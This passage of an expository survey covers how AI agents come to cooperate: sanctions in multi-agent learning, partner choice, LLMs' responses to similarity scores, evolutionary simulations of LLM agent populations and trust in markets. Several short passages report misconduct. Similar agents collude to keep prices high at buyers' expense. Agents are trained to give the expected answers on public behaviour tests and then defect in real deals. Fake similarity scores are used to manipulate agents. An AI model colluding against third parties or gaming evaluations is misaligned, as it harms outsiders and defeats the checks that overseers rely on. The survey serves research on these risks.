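- +α if it punished conduct that the classifier gave at least a 50% chance of being punished;
- −β if it punished conduct below that threshold;
- 0 if it did not punish.

In most runs β was twice α, so an agent lost more reward by punishing the wrong agent than it gained by punishing the right one. The researchers tested the method in two games in which agents must agree on a goal and then work towards it. In one, berries grow faster when more of the field is the same colour, but agents prefer different colours. In the other, apples grow only if the agents mostly clean one of two kinds of pollution. An agent's colour shows what work it did last, or is grey if it has recently been eating instead.

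With the classifier, groups settled on one goal more often and earned more in total, even after subtracting the penalties for being punished. Agents with it fired about as often as ordinary agents in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the improvement came from better-aimed punishment.

The method strengthens whatever pattern of punishment appears early in training, whether or not it is useful. Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary agents but worse than those with the full record. The benefit also faded if the classifier kept learning throughout training, possibly because it forgot how to treat behavior that had disappeared, so the researchers froze it partway through. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*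 (2026) investigates whether people also learn rules of enforcement by watching others punish.

Practice at enforcing a pointless rule can also help agents enforce a useful one. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), eight agents gathered berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous and, after 100 steps, cut the value of later berries to 1 point. The delay made it difficult for agents to connect the loss to the poisonous berry.

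The researchers then made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one looked a different colour to the others, and any of them could punish it. An agent lost 35 points when it was hit. The punisher gained 15 points for hitting a marked agent and lost 20 for hitting any other. Punishment came much sooner than the effect of the poison, so agents learned to avoid the berry more easily and earned more, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment. They earned more still when the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo.

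Köster and colleagues explain that enforcement skills carry over between rules. To punish, an agent has to notice a marked agent, approach it and aim, whichever berry the marked agent ate, but it has to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately. A second taboo gives agents more violators to practise on, and once they punish reliably, they all learn faster which berries to avoid. The benefit appeared in the middle stages of learning in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the work.

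In both sets of experiments, the designers rewarded agents for punishing, which removes the second-order dilemma. If agents belong to different owners, someone has to provide that reward, or each owner must train its own agent to value punishing. The berry experiment also doesn't involve a social dilemma, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it. A free rider in a public goods game gains by breaking the rule, so fines would have to outweigh that gain to enforce contributions.

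## What changes when agents can choose their partners?

An agent that can leave a defector doesn't have to give up some of its own payoff to fine the defector, or persuade anyone else to do so. It finds a new partner, and the defector has to look for someone else to cheat. If enough cooperators do this, they end up dealing mostly with one another, and defectors are left with each other. Partner choice therefore creates assortment, and cooperators do better than defectors once r, the extra chance of meeting one's own type, exceeds c/b.

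### Four agents that can leave

Suppose four agents swap datasets in pairs over repeated rounds. Two always cooperate and two always defect. The first pairs form at random. After each round, a cooperator stays with a partner that cooperated and leaves one that defected, and all agents without a partner pair off at random again.

Four agents can pair off in three ways, and only one puts the two cooperators together, so the cooperators have a 1/3 chance of meeting in the first round. They have the same chance in each later round until they meet, and then they stay together, so the chance that they are together in round n is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. Here r is a cooperator's chance of having a cooperative partner minus a defector's chance of having one.

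| Round | Chance that the cooperators are together | r | Cooperator's average points | Defector's average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| **2** | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.89 |
| **3** | 0.70 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 1.59 |
| **4** | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| **8** | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.92 | 1.08 |

At first, r is negative because an agent cannot be its own partner. It passes 1/2 in the fourth round, and from then on the cooperators earn more per round than the defectors. The cooperators need eight rounds to make up for their early losses.

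The option to leave also deters cheating within a cooperating pair. If one cooperator cheated the other once, it would gain 1 point but lose its partner. In a long game, it could then expect to spend two rounds with defectors, losing 2 points in each, before the two cooperators met again.

This works only if good partnerships last. Suppose a cooperating pair sometimes splits up for unrelated reasons, and all four agents then pair off again. In the long run, r stays above 1/2 only if the chance of a split after each round is below 1/6. Every split gives the defectors another chance to pair with a cooperator, and the cooperator can't recognise a defector until it has lost a round.

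### Experience, records and resemblance

The cooperators in this example choose partners from their own experience, so they don't need a log or anyone else's judgement, but they don't know to leave a defector until it has cheated them. MindBlog (2018) reprints the summary of an experiment in which people cooperated at very high rates when they could cut links to defectors and form new ones, even without any information about reputations. The experiment also found realistic conditions in which people with fixed partners cooperated just as much, so choosing partners is not always necessary for high cooperation.

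An agent that chooses partners by their record of past behavior can avoid a defector before their first deal, but only if the record is accurate and tied to an identity the defector can't discard. An agent can also prefer partners that resemble it, such as those that run on the same model or answer test questions the way it does. This requires no history, but it helps only if agents that are similar in these ways also behave similarly as partners.

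### Learning to choose by record

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) tested whether selfish reinforcement-learning agents would learn to choose partners well. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which is equivalent to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. In each round, every agent saw every other agent's last move, picked one of them and played against it once. The chosen agent could not refuse, and several agents could choose the same partner. Each agent had one network for picking partners and another for playing, and it earned points only from playing.

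Since an agent saw only one past move, it could learn just four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move, or do the opposite. The population went through four stages:

1. For about 2,500 episodes, nearly all agents learned to defect. They were still bad at choosing, so cooperating did not attract partners.
2. Agents then learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, and to cheat them. Exploitation replaced mutual defection as the usual outcome.
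3. From about episode 5,000, agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected, and exploitation fell steeply. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of the agents that others picked had cooperated in their last encounter.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, a large majority of encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents copied their partner's last move.

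When the researchers paired agents at random instead, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. The comparison covers 14 runs and isolates the effect of choice well. But choice at first helped defectors, because it let them find cooperators to exploit. Cooperators survived that stage partly because others picked them more often, so they played more games. No payoff in this game is below zero, so cooperators lost no points when they were exploited. If each gift had taken a point from the giver, as in the plain donation game, being picked more often by defectors would have lowered cooperators' scores, and the second stage might not have led to the third.

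Anastassacos and colleagues call the final strategy tit-for-tat, but it is closer to image scoring, because the partner's last move, which the agent copies, was often towards someone else. It shares image scoring's weakness that an agent that defected against a defector looked like a defector in the next round, and others picked it less often. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and earned the most, although they depended on the copiers to keep defectors in check.

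The result also depended on how often agents tried random moves. When they tried them more often, the population went through the stages faster but cooperated less at the end. When they tried them too rarely, the population failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

A defector in this experiment could always reach a cooperator, because nobody could turn it down. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), which studies partner choice in combination with punishment and reputation, has the same rule and requires each pair to play ten rounds. Sellers can usually decline a buyer, so these designs probably understate how well cooperators can protect themselves.

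### People who can change their links

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) tested partner choice with people recruited online. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment's design. Groups averaged 20 people, with a fifth of all possible links in place at the start. In each round, a participant either gave up 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or did nothing. Another round followed with probability 0.8.

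In some groups, the links never changed. In others, the software picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round, showed one member of each pair how the other had just behaved, and let that member make or break the link. At the 10% rate in a group of 20, about one person per round decided whether to link to any given participant. At the 30% rate, about three did.

Cooperation declined when the links were fixed, when the experimenters reshuffled them every round, and when only 10% of pairs could change whether they were linked. It stayed high when 30% could. Participants mostly cut links to defectors and formed links to cooperators, so cooperating brought them better neighbours.

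The benefit-to-cost ratio was 2, as in the dataset swap, and a continuation probability of 0.8 is well above the threshold for cooperation in pairs. Cooperation probably failed in the fixed networks because participants had to treat all their neighbours alike, as in a public goods game. Cutting a link, by contrast, affected only the defector.

When Jordan and colleagues reanalysed the data, they also found that defectors in the networks that changed fastest were fairly likely to switch to cooperation even if their neighbours defected. They suggest that these participants wanted to attract new partners. Across all rounds, though, people in every type of network were more likely to start cooperating if more of their neighbours cooperated, so the effect may be limited to the early rounds, when new links formed most often.

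Changing partners faster can increase or reduce cooperation. In the model in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, cooperators eliminate defectors once links change fast enough relative to strategies. But *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013), which tested 1,529 people in 90 networks, found the most cooperation at intermediate rates. When links changed too slowly, people kept many of them, even to defectors. When links changed too fast, defectors attached themselves to cooperators faster than cooperators could get away, and the cooperators started to defect. Software agents can look for new partners far faster than people can, so their links may change too fast to sustain the most cooperation unless the agents can refuse a link.

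People also need to be able to choose particular partners. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), participants could move around a grid and played whoever was next to them. Being able to move had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because those at the edges stopped tolerating neighbouring defectors.

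### Why resemblance could justify cooperation

Exact copies of a program would make the same choice, but most partners are only partly alike. Suppose agent A thinks there is a chance s that B will make the same choice as A, and that otherwise B decides independently and cooperates with probability p. A's expected points in the dataset swap are then

cooperate: 2s + (1 − s)2p

defect: s + (1 − s)(1 + 2p)

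Cooperating is better by 2s − 1, so A should cooperate if s exceeds 1/2, whatever p is. In any donation game, the threshold is s > c/b, the same as for assortment.

This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to judge an act by what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had chosen that act. A's cooperation is evidence that B, which reasons in a similar way, is cooperating too. Causal decision theory counts only an act's effects, so it recommends defecting even if s = 1. Evidential theorists can reply that agents whose reasoning leads them to cooperate with a close copy get 2 points, while those whose reasoning leads them to defect get 1. Causal theorists answer that B's choice was already settled in each case, and that the cooperator would have scored one point more by defecting.

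*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium in which an agent considering a new strategy assumes that its partner will switch too, with a probability equal to their similarity. In the dataset swap, mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium when similarity is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when it is below. By contrast, universal defection is always an equilibrium under repetition and reputation.

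### How language models respond to a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues also tested nine models on a single round of the dataset swap. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own. Both players knew the score, and each model answered ten times at each level. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

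Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so in 70% of cases, but it never cooperated at 100%. In sample explanations at 100%, both GPT and Claude argued that an identical partner would also see that defection is dominant. An evidential decision theorist would reply that if they had concluded they should cooperate, an identical partner would have concluded the same.

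Several models responded to the payoffs much as the formula predicts. Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, which lowered the threshold to 20%, and to 10, which lowered it to 10%. In these versions, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once scores reached a level between 10% and 30%. The models rarely mentioned the players' combined payoff in their explanations, so they seem to have cooperated out of self-interest.

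The models did worse in the three-player public goods game, where the threshold is also 1/2. DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed. The researchers note that when a model has a 50% similarity to each partner, there is only a 25% chance that both will match its choice. But this shouldn't matter to a model that maximises its expected points, because each partner's contribution earns it 0.5 points separately.

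The prompt's wording also affected cooperation. When the researchers replaced "similar" with "different" and reversed the score, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

### Does the score have to mean anything?

The calculation makes sense only if the score predicts what the partner will do. To test whether models account for this, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from sources such as exam questions, moral dilemmas, a questionnaire about everyday interests, the prisoner's dilemma itself, or random die rolls and coin tosses unrelated to either agent. Cooperation hardly depended on the source. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random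 score reached 100%. The researchers note that people can make the same mistake, since they tend to be more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

The researchers then computed real similarity scores for five models in two ways. The first was the rate at which two models gave the same answers. For the second, a model judged how similar its partner's answers and explanations were to its own way of thinking, without seeing its own answers. The models then played the dataset swap with these scores. Average payoffs range from 1, if everyone defects, to 2, if everyone cooperates.

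| Source of the score | Agreement between answers | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| **Personality questions** | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| **Decision-theory problems** | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** (expert-level questions) | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models' answers on the exam differed so much that they defected almost every time when they saw the agreement score. When they judged their similarity themselves, they considered it high enough to cooperate in most cases. Kundu and colleagues conclude that models can greatly overestimate how similar they are to others. The exam alone is weak evidence for this, because two models that reason alike can still get a hard question wrong in different ways. Stronger evidence is that the judgements depended much more on which model was judging than on which model it was judging.

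A high agreement score can be accurate and still fail to predict whether a partner will cooperate. Excluding the exam agreement scores, every pair of the five models scored at least 62%, yet GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated in the main experiment. A partner that cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini because their agreement score is 80% gets nothing, while GPT-5.4 mini gets 3 points.

### Markers that defectors can copy

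If a label makes others cooperate, defectors have a reason to copy it. Suppose half of a large population carries a label, cooperates with anyone else who carries it, and defects against everyone else. The other half always defects. In the dataset swap, a labeled cooperator averages 1.5 points and an unlabeled defector averages 1. The first defector to copy the label averages 2, because every cooperator now cooperates with it. If all the defectors copy it, the cooperators average 1 and the defectors average 2, the same gap as when agents meet at random and cannot tell one another apart.

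Biologists call this kind of marker a "green beard". It can sustain cooperation only if a defector would lose more than it gains by copying the marker, or if others can detect a fake. An agent can easily claim to run on a certain model, and Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use invented similarity scores to manipulate agents.

Verifying which model an agent runs would not be enough, since its owner could tell it to exploit others, and it would then behave differently from a cooperative agent running the same model. An exact copy would need the same model, surrounding software and prompt, which an owner may not want to disclose. A partner would learn more of what it needs to know from tests of behaviour, but an owner could train an agent to give the expected answers on a public test and still defect in a real deal.

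### Newcomers, closed groups and copies of one model

Assortment protects cooperators by keeping others out, including other cooperators. Suppose the two cooperators in the four-agent example have paired up, and a third cooperator replaces one of the defectors. The newcomer can only deal with the remaining defector, so it gets 0 points a round and would get 1 by defecting. The established pair already earns 2 points each and gains nothing by letting it in. If agents choose partners by record, the problem is worse, because they distrust agents without a record and a newcomer needs a first deal to start one.

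*Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* (2022) describes the resulting network as a dense core of cooperators surrounded by defectors. Defectors also ended up at the edge in the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues. Inequality there was greatest in the third stage, while cooperation was still spreading. Under their rules, newcomers avoided the worst outcome, being left without a partner, because every agent could pick a partner each round and nobody could refuse.

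Exclusion can also lead defectors to cooperate if they have a chance to be accepted again. An agent that nobody will ever deal with again has no such incentive. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that in an experiment by Rand and colleagues, participants who had refused to give were twice as eager to cooperate after others excluded them.

If agents favour copies of themselves, the most common model gains an advantage unrelated to how well it behaves. Suppose 60% of agents run on model X and 40% on model Y, partners meet at random, and each agent cooperates only with its own model. Agents on X then average 1.6 points and those on Y average 1.4. Owners who want higher earnings will switch to X, which widens the gap.

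Some evidence suggests that models respond to a partner's identity. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment by Long and Teplica in which models changed their contributions to a repeated public goods game when told they were playing with their own model, identified by name. They also cite work by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who found that cooperation was more closely tied to expecting a partner to reason the same way than to sharing a model. Testing whether such preferences lead to closed groups requires agents that can choose their partners. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) meets this requirement by letting groups of eight language-model agents keep, drop or add links. Some groups run on a single model, while others have two agents on each of four models.

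Cooperation between similar agents can also harm third parties. Tewolde warns that agents may collude at others' expense. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, which is one of the games in the similarity experiments, two sellers cooperate by both naming the highest price. Gemini responded to similarity scores in this game much as it did in the dataset swap, so a high score led it to keep its price high. Buyers, who are not players in the game, would pay that price.

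## Does cooperation last when opportunists are present?

Owners can drop an agent that earns little and copy one that earns more, so the mix of agents in a market changes over time. If defectors earn more than cooperators, copying spreads defection. Replicator dynamics, which Tewolde and colleagues used in CoopEval, describes this process.

### The share that tit-for-tat needs

Suppose agents pair off at random for the dataset swap, and each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a pairing lasts five rounds on average. An agent's expected points per pairing are:

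| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays tit-for-tat** | 10 | 4 |
| **Agent always defects** | 7 | 5 |

Two tit-for-tat players get 2 points in each of the five rounds. Against a defector, tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, while the defector gets 3 and then 1 each time. If x is the share of the population that plays tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat earns more when

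10x + 4(1 − x) > 7x + 5(1 − x), which simplifies to x > 1/4.

When 30% of the population plays tit-for-tat, those agents average 5.8 points and defectors average 5.6, so tit-for-tat spreads. When 20% play it, they average 5.2 points and defectors average 5.4, so tit-for-tat dies out.

This is the threshold of (1 − δ)/δ from Nowak's model, so it rises as pairings get shorter, and if they last only two rounds on average, no share of tit-for-tat players is enough. Errors raise it too. If each intended move has a 10% chance of being reversed, tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other's accidents and earn 8.6 points per pairing instead of 10, while defectors benefit when their partners cooperate by mistake. At five rounds per pairing, the threshold rises from 25% to 56%. With 10% errors and pairings of 2.5 rounds, defectors earn more even if nearly everyone else plays tit-for-tat.

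### How unconditional cooperators let defectors back in

Once the defectors are gone, an agent that always cooperates earns the same 10 points as a tit-for-tat player, so the share of unconditional cooperators can rise by chance, which biologists call drift. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes the same weakness in populations that rely on image scoring.

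A defector gets 15 points from an unconditional cooperator but only 7 from a tit-for-tat player. If a share y of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always cooperate, a lone defector averages 7y + 15(1 − y). This is more than the 10 points the others earn when y is below 5/8, so defectors can return once unconditional cooperators exceed three eighths of the population.

Their return need not be permanent. The table shows what replicator dynamics predicts after a few defectors enter.

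| Tit-for-tat share before | Highest share of defectors | Final population |
|---|---|---|
| **70%** | They never spread | No defectors |
| **50%** | About 8% | 77% tit-for-tat, no defectors |
| **30%** | About 57% | 99% tit-for-tat, no defectors |
| **20%** | 100% | Only defectors |

Defectors do best against unconditional cooperators, which decline faster than tit-for-tat players do. As the unconditional cooperators run out, the defectors are left with tit-for-tat players and each other. Whether the defectors win depends on the starting proportions. Let u and v be the numbers of unconditional cooperators and defectors per tit-for-tat player. The quantity (3 − u − v) × u^(1/4) stays constant throughout the invasion. If it starts positive, u + v can never reach 3, so tit-for-tat never falls below a quarter of the population and eventually drives out the defectors. If it starts negative, the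 defectors take over.

If monitoring a partner lowers a player's score, unconditional cooperators spread steadily, rather than by drift, while defectors are rare. Suppose a tit-for-tat player loses 0.1 points per pairing by monitoring. Before that loss, it scores 4 points more than an unconditional cooperator in each pairing with a defector, so unconditional cooperators earn more whenever defectors make up less than 2.5% of the population.

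Language-model agents use tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to make such checks. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve arithmetic problems. They replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose prompts were reworded copies of profitable agents' prompts. When agents had to pay for each token they wrote, prompts that discouraged them from showing their working became more common. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in 25 rounds, although wrong answers earned no more than right ones. Agents that don't check their partners could spread in the same way while defectors are rare.

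### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes appear to have been the first to test whether language models develop cooperation over generations of a donor game. Each generation had 12 agents running on the same model, each starting with 10 units. In every round, a donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount. Agents alternated between the two roles for 12 rounds and never met the same partner twice. A donor could see what its recipient had last given, what the recipient of that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

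The richer half of the agents then went on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. The researchers repeated this for ten generations, with five runs per model.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer on average over the generations, which means they gave more. GPT-4o agents grew slightly poorer in all five runs. The average wealth of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, because several runs improved and then crashed. In two sample strategies from GPT-4o, the opening donation fell from 20% of the agent's resources in the first generation to 6% in the tenth, while in two from Claude it rose from 40% to 62%.

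Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. First-generation donations in those runs averaged 50%, 53% and 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society will end in defection if initial cooperation is below some threshold, which would match the arithmetic for tit-for-tat. But if first-generation donations had no effect, the three successful runs would still have had the three highest averages one time in ten.

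It is also unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. The survivors were more generous than the eliminated agents in only six generations of its best run. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so part of the rise may come from how Claude rewrites a strategy. Pilgrim and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by randomly choosing which agents to remove and which prompts to copy. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, although with ten runs this could be chance.

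### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing one move at a time. They used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The procedure was:

1. A model writes 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral.
2. A model turns each strategy into a short program.
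3. Twelve agents, each with one attitude, all play one another for 1,000 rounds. For each match, an agent draws a random strategy from those written for its attitude.
4. The simulation copies one agent, favouring those that earned more, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until only one attitude is left.

This is called a Moran process. If all attitudes earned the same, each would win with a probability equal to its starting share.

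In a population that started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies won 66% of the time, almost exactly their starting share of 67%. The two figures are close because aggressive and cooperative agents scored about the same overall. Cooperative agents averaged 3.00 points a round with each other and 1.55 against aggressive agents. Aggressive agents averaged 2.09 against cooperative agents and 1.81 with each other. An agent's average scores against its 11 partners add up to about 21.4, whether it is aggressive or cooperative. With fewer cooperative and neutral agents, aggressive agents would have had an advantage.

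*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. Runs started with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive agents and two of each other attitude. In half the conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude won, in percent. The three numbers in each cell are for three ways of asking for a strategy: directly, through a real-world scenario such as a trade negotiation, and directly with a request to criticise and rewrite the first draft.

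| | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2, 5, 23 | 24, 28, 29 | 12, 32, 59 | 60, 64, 62 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2, 24, 21 | 20, 40, 36 | 24, 65, 56 | 61, 77, 73 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14, 19, 27 | 31, 36, 32 | 36, 60, 62 | 63, 70, 66 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2, 12, 4 | 14, 31, 25 | 22, 46, 28 | 52, 66, 60 |
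| **Expected by chance** | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Without errors, aggressive strategies always won less often than chance would predict, even when they started as the majority. When all attitudes started with equal shares, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve cases and neutral ones in the other two. The neutral strategies were hardly a separate type, since those from the direct prompt nearly always cooperated with cooperative partners.

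Errors helped aggression in every case from an equal start. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is because a partner can no longer tell an attempt at exploitation from an accident. However, most results with errors are close to the starting shares, as expected if errors simply made the attitudes earn more similar amounts. With an aggressive majority and errors, only three of the twelve results exceed 67%, and one of those, at 70%, is within sampling error.

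Asking Claude to criticise its draft strategies raised aggression's success from 12% to 59% when aggressive agents started in the majority. The revised strategies were better at exploiting partners without provoking endless retaliation, but they also did less damage to each other. How much an aggressive win would lower payoffs therefore depends heavily on the prompt. A population of only Claude's aggressive agents would average 2.43 points a round with the revised strategies and 1.00 with the originals, compared with 3 for full cooperation.

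The design strongly favours cooperation, since losing the first of 1,000 rounds to a defector barely matters. With these payoffs, even if only about one agent in 2,000 played tit-for-tat, it would outperform constant defection. Zúñiga Bolívar finds that a model's developer predicts the results better than its generation does, but cautions against treating the developer as the cause. The two Gemini models differed considerably, and a model from the same developer turned each model's strategies into code, so differences in programming skill may have affected the results.

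### Groups in which nobody can single out a defector

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a much less hopeful result with groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users, each with an agent that ran on one of three small models and had instructions to be selfish or collective-minded. The agents played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64 and saw only how many members had cooperated in the previous round. Users then compared earnings with a random peer and were more likely to copy the peer's model and instructions if the peer had earned more.

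The table shows the averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare is scaled from 0%, the lowest total the group could earn, to 100%, the highest.

| | Groups of 4: collective agents | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective agents | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Avoiding a shared disaster** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Harvesting a shared resource** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

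The researchers suggest that small groups did better because some happened to contain only collective agents, whose high earnings encouraged copying. This form of assortment becomes very unlikely in groups of 64. In the public goods game, group size also changed the incentives. The pot always doubled, so a contributor got back 0.5 points per point contributed in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

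GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player matches, but in the public goods game with groups of 64, its selfish strategies came to make up more than 65% of the population. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the method of selection explains the difference between the studies. The games themselves are a likely reason, because an agent can retaliate against a single partner but cannot target one free rider among 63 others.

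### Cooperating until the last profitable moment

The defectors in the arithmetic above defect from the start, so partners can identify them immediately. An opportunist cooperates as long as that benefits it, then defects.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments between language models and well-known strategies. The prompt gave the chance that a match would end after each round. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less as this chance rose, from 85% of its moves at 10% to 77% at 25% and 2% at 75%. GPT-4o mini cooperated about as often as Gemini at 10%, but in 96% of its moves at 75%.

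After each phase, higher-scoring types gained copies and lower-scoring types lost them. In the tournament with the 75% chance, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 16 by the fifth phase, and GPT-4o mini was gone by the third. The other eight agents left in the fifth phase played a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. At 25%, the population did not change, but this may be partly due to rounding, because a type with two copies had to score roughly 12% above average to gain a third. The researchers ran each tournament once, so small differences mean little.

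An opportunist can defect even more safely when the last round is known. Suppose every dataset swap lasts exactly five rounds and the agents know it. Some agents play tit-for-tat throughout, others play tit-for-tat but always defect in the last round, and others do the same but defect in the last two. The table shows the row player's total.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner defects in last round | Partner defects in last two |
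|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| **Defects in last round** | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| **Defects in last two** | 10 | 10 | 8 |

An agent that defects only in the last round never earns less than one that plays tit-for-tat throughout, and usually earns more, so late defection spreads. Once more than half the population defects in the last round, defecting in the last two rounds earns more. Defection then keeps moving earlier, one round at a time. The score for a pair of identical agents falls from 10 points to 9, then 8, and eventually 5, when nobody cooperates. If the game instead ends at random, with the same average length, no agent can plan for the last round, and tit-for-tat holds out against these late defectors.

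Language models have not consistently taken this first step. In the ten-round games of Pal and colleagues, only GPT-5 defected when it knew a round was the last. Vallinder and Hughes hid the number of rounds from the agents to prevent such behaviour. One of Claude's tenth-generation strategies still included a rule to raise donations by 7% in the final 14% of rounds, but it never took effect because the agents did not know when the game would end.

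Willis, Zhao and colleagues found that in seven-round public goods games with four players, Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than those of the other models until the final round, when they were slightly more likely to defect. In the 20-round games, even groups made up only of these agents did well. But when users could copy one another, these strategies made up only 16% of the final population in groups of 64, far behind GPT's selfish strategies, which hardly cooperated. Harsher opportunists can therefore displace those that do little harm among themselves.

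An end date is most useful to an opportunist if only the opportunist knows it. A seller's agent whose owner will close or rename the shop tomorrow can cheat today's buyer without facing retaliation, while the buyer sees an ordinary seller with a good record. Experiments with random match lengths don't capture this advantage, because neither player knows when the match will end.

### Do people adopt agents this way?

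These simulations all assume that higher earnings lead to more copies. Vallinder and Hughes say that a new generation in their experiment could represent users switching to agents that do better, or providers replacing the models and prompts of agents that do badly. They acknowledge that real releases and users' decisions do not happen all at once. Willis, Zhao and colleagues assume that users tell one another what they earned and which model and instructions they used. The researchers leave out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and preferences unrelated to earnings, and present their results as signs of risk, not predictions. A firm may also keep a profitable prompt secret, which would slow the copying.

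Pilgrim and colleagues show that copying prompts is enough to change agents' behaviour, even if the agents know nothing about the incentives. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every final prompt descended from a single original. But they built the copying into the simulation, and their agents never interacted with one another. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a continuing dispute about real AI systems. Hendrycks argues that the conditions for evolution will eventually be met, while Boudry and Friederich are among those who question how serious or near the threat is.

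Replicator dynamics also assumes gradual change, whereas a developer can update a model for all its users on the same day. In the first example, reciprocators spread among defectors only if they make up more than a quarter of the population. A developer whose model runs 30% of the agents could take the population past that threshold with one update and undo the change with another.

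## How do agents deal with one another in marketplaces?

In the simulations of changing populations, researchers set the payoffs and paired the agents. In a market, an agent has to find a partner and agree on a price before either side can cheat. Bargaining well and keeping a bargain are different abilities, and an experiment can test either one alone.

### What a dishonest seller stands to lose

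Economists have studied trust in markets with human participants. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) compared laboratory markets of strangers, strangers with feedback, and lasting partners. These three markets differ in how likely a seller's next customer is to know that the seller has cheated before. Resnick and colleagues (2006) ran a controlled experiment on eBay.

Take the data file from earlier, where an honest sale earns the seller 1 and taking the money without sending the file earns it 2. Let δ be the chance that another customer follows the present one, and q the chance that this customer knows about an earlier fraud and stays away. An honest seller expects 1/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that always cheats gets 2 from its first customer and 2(1 − q) on average from each later one, or

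2 + 2(1 − q)δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty pays at least as well if qδ ≥ 1/2.

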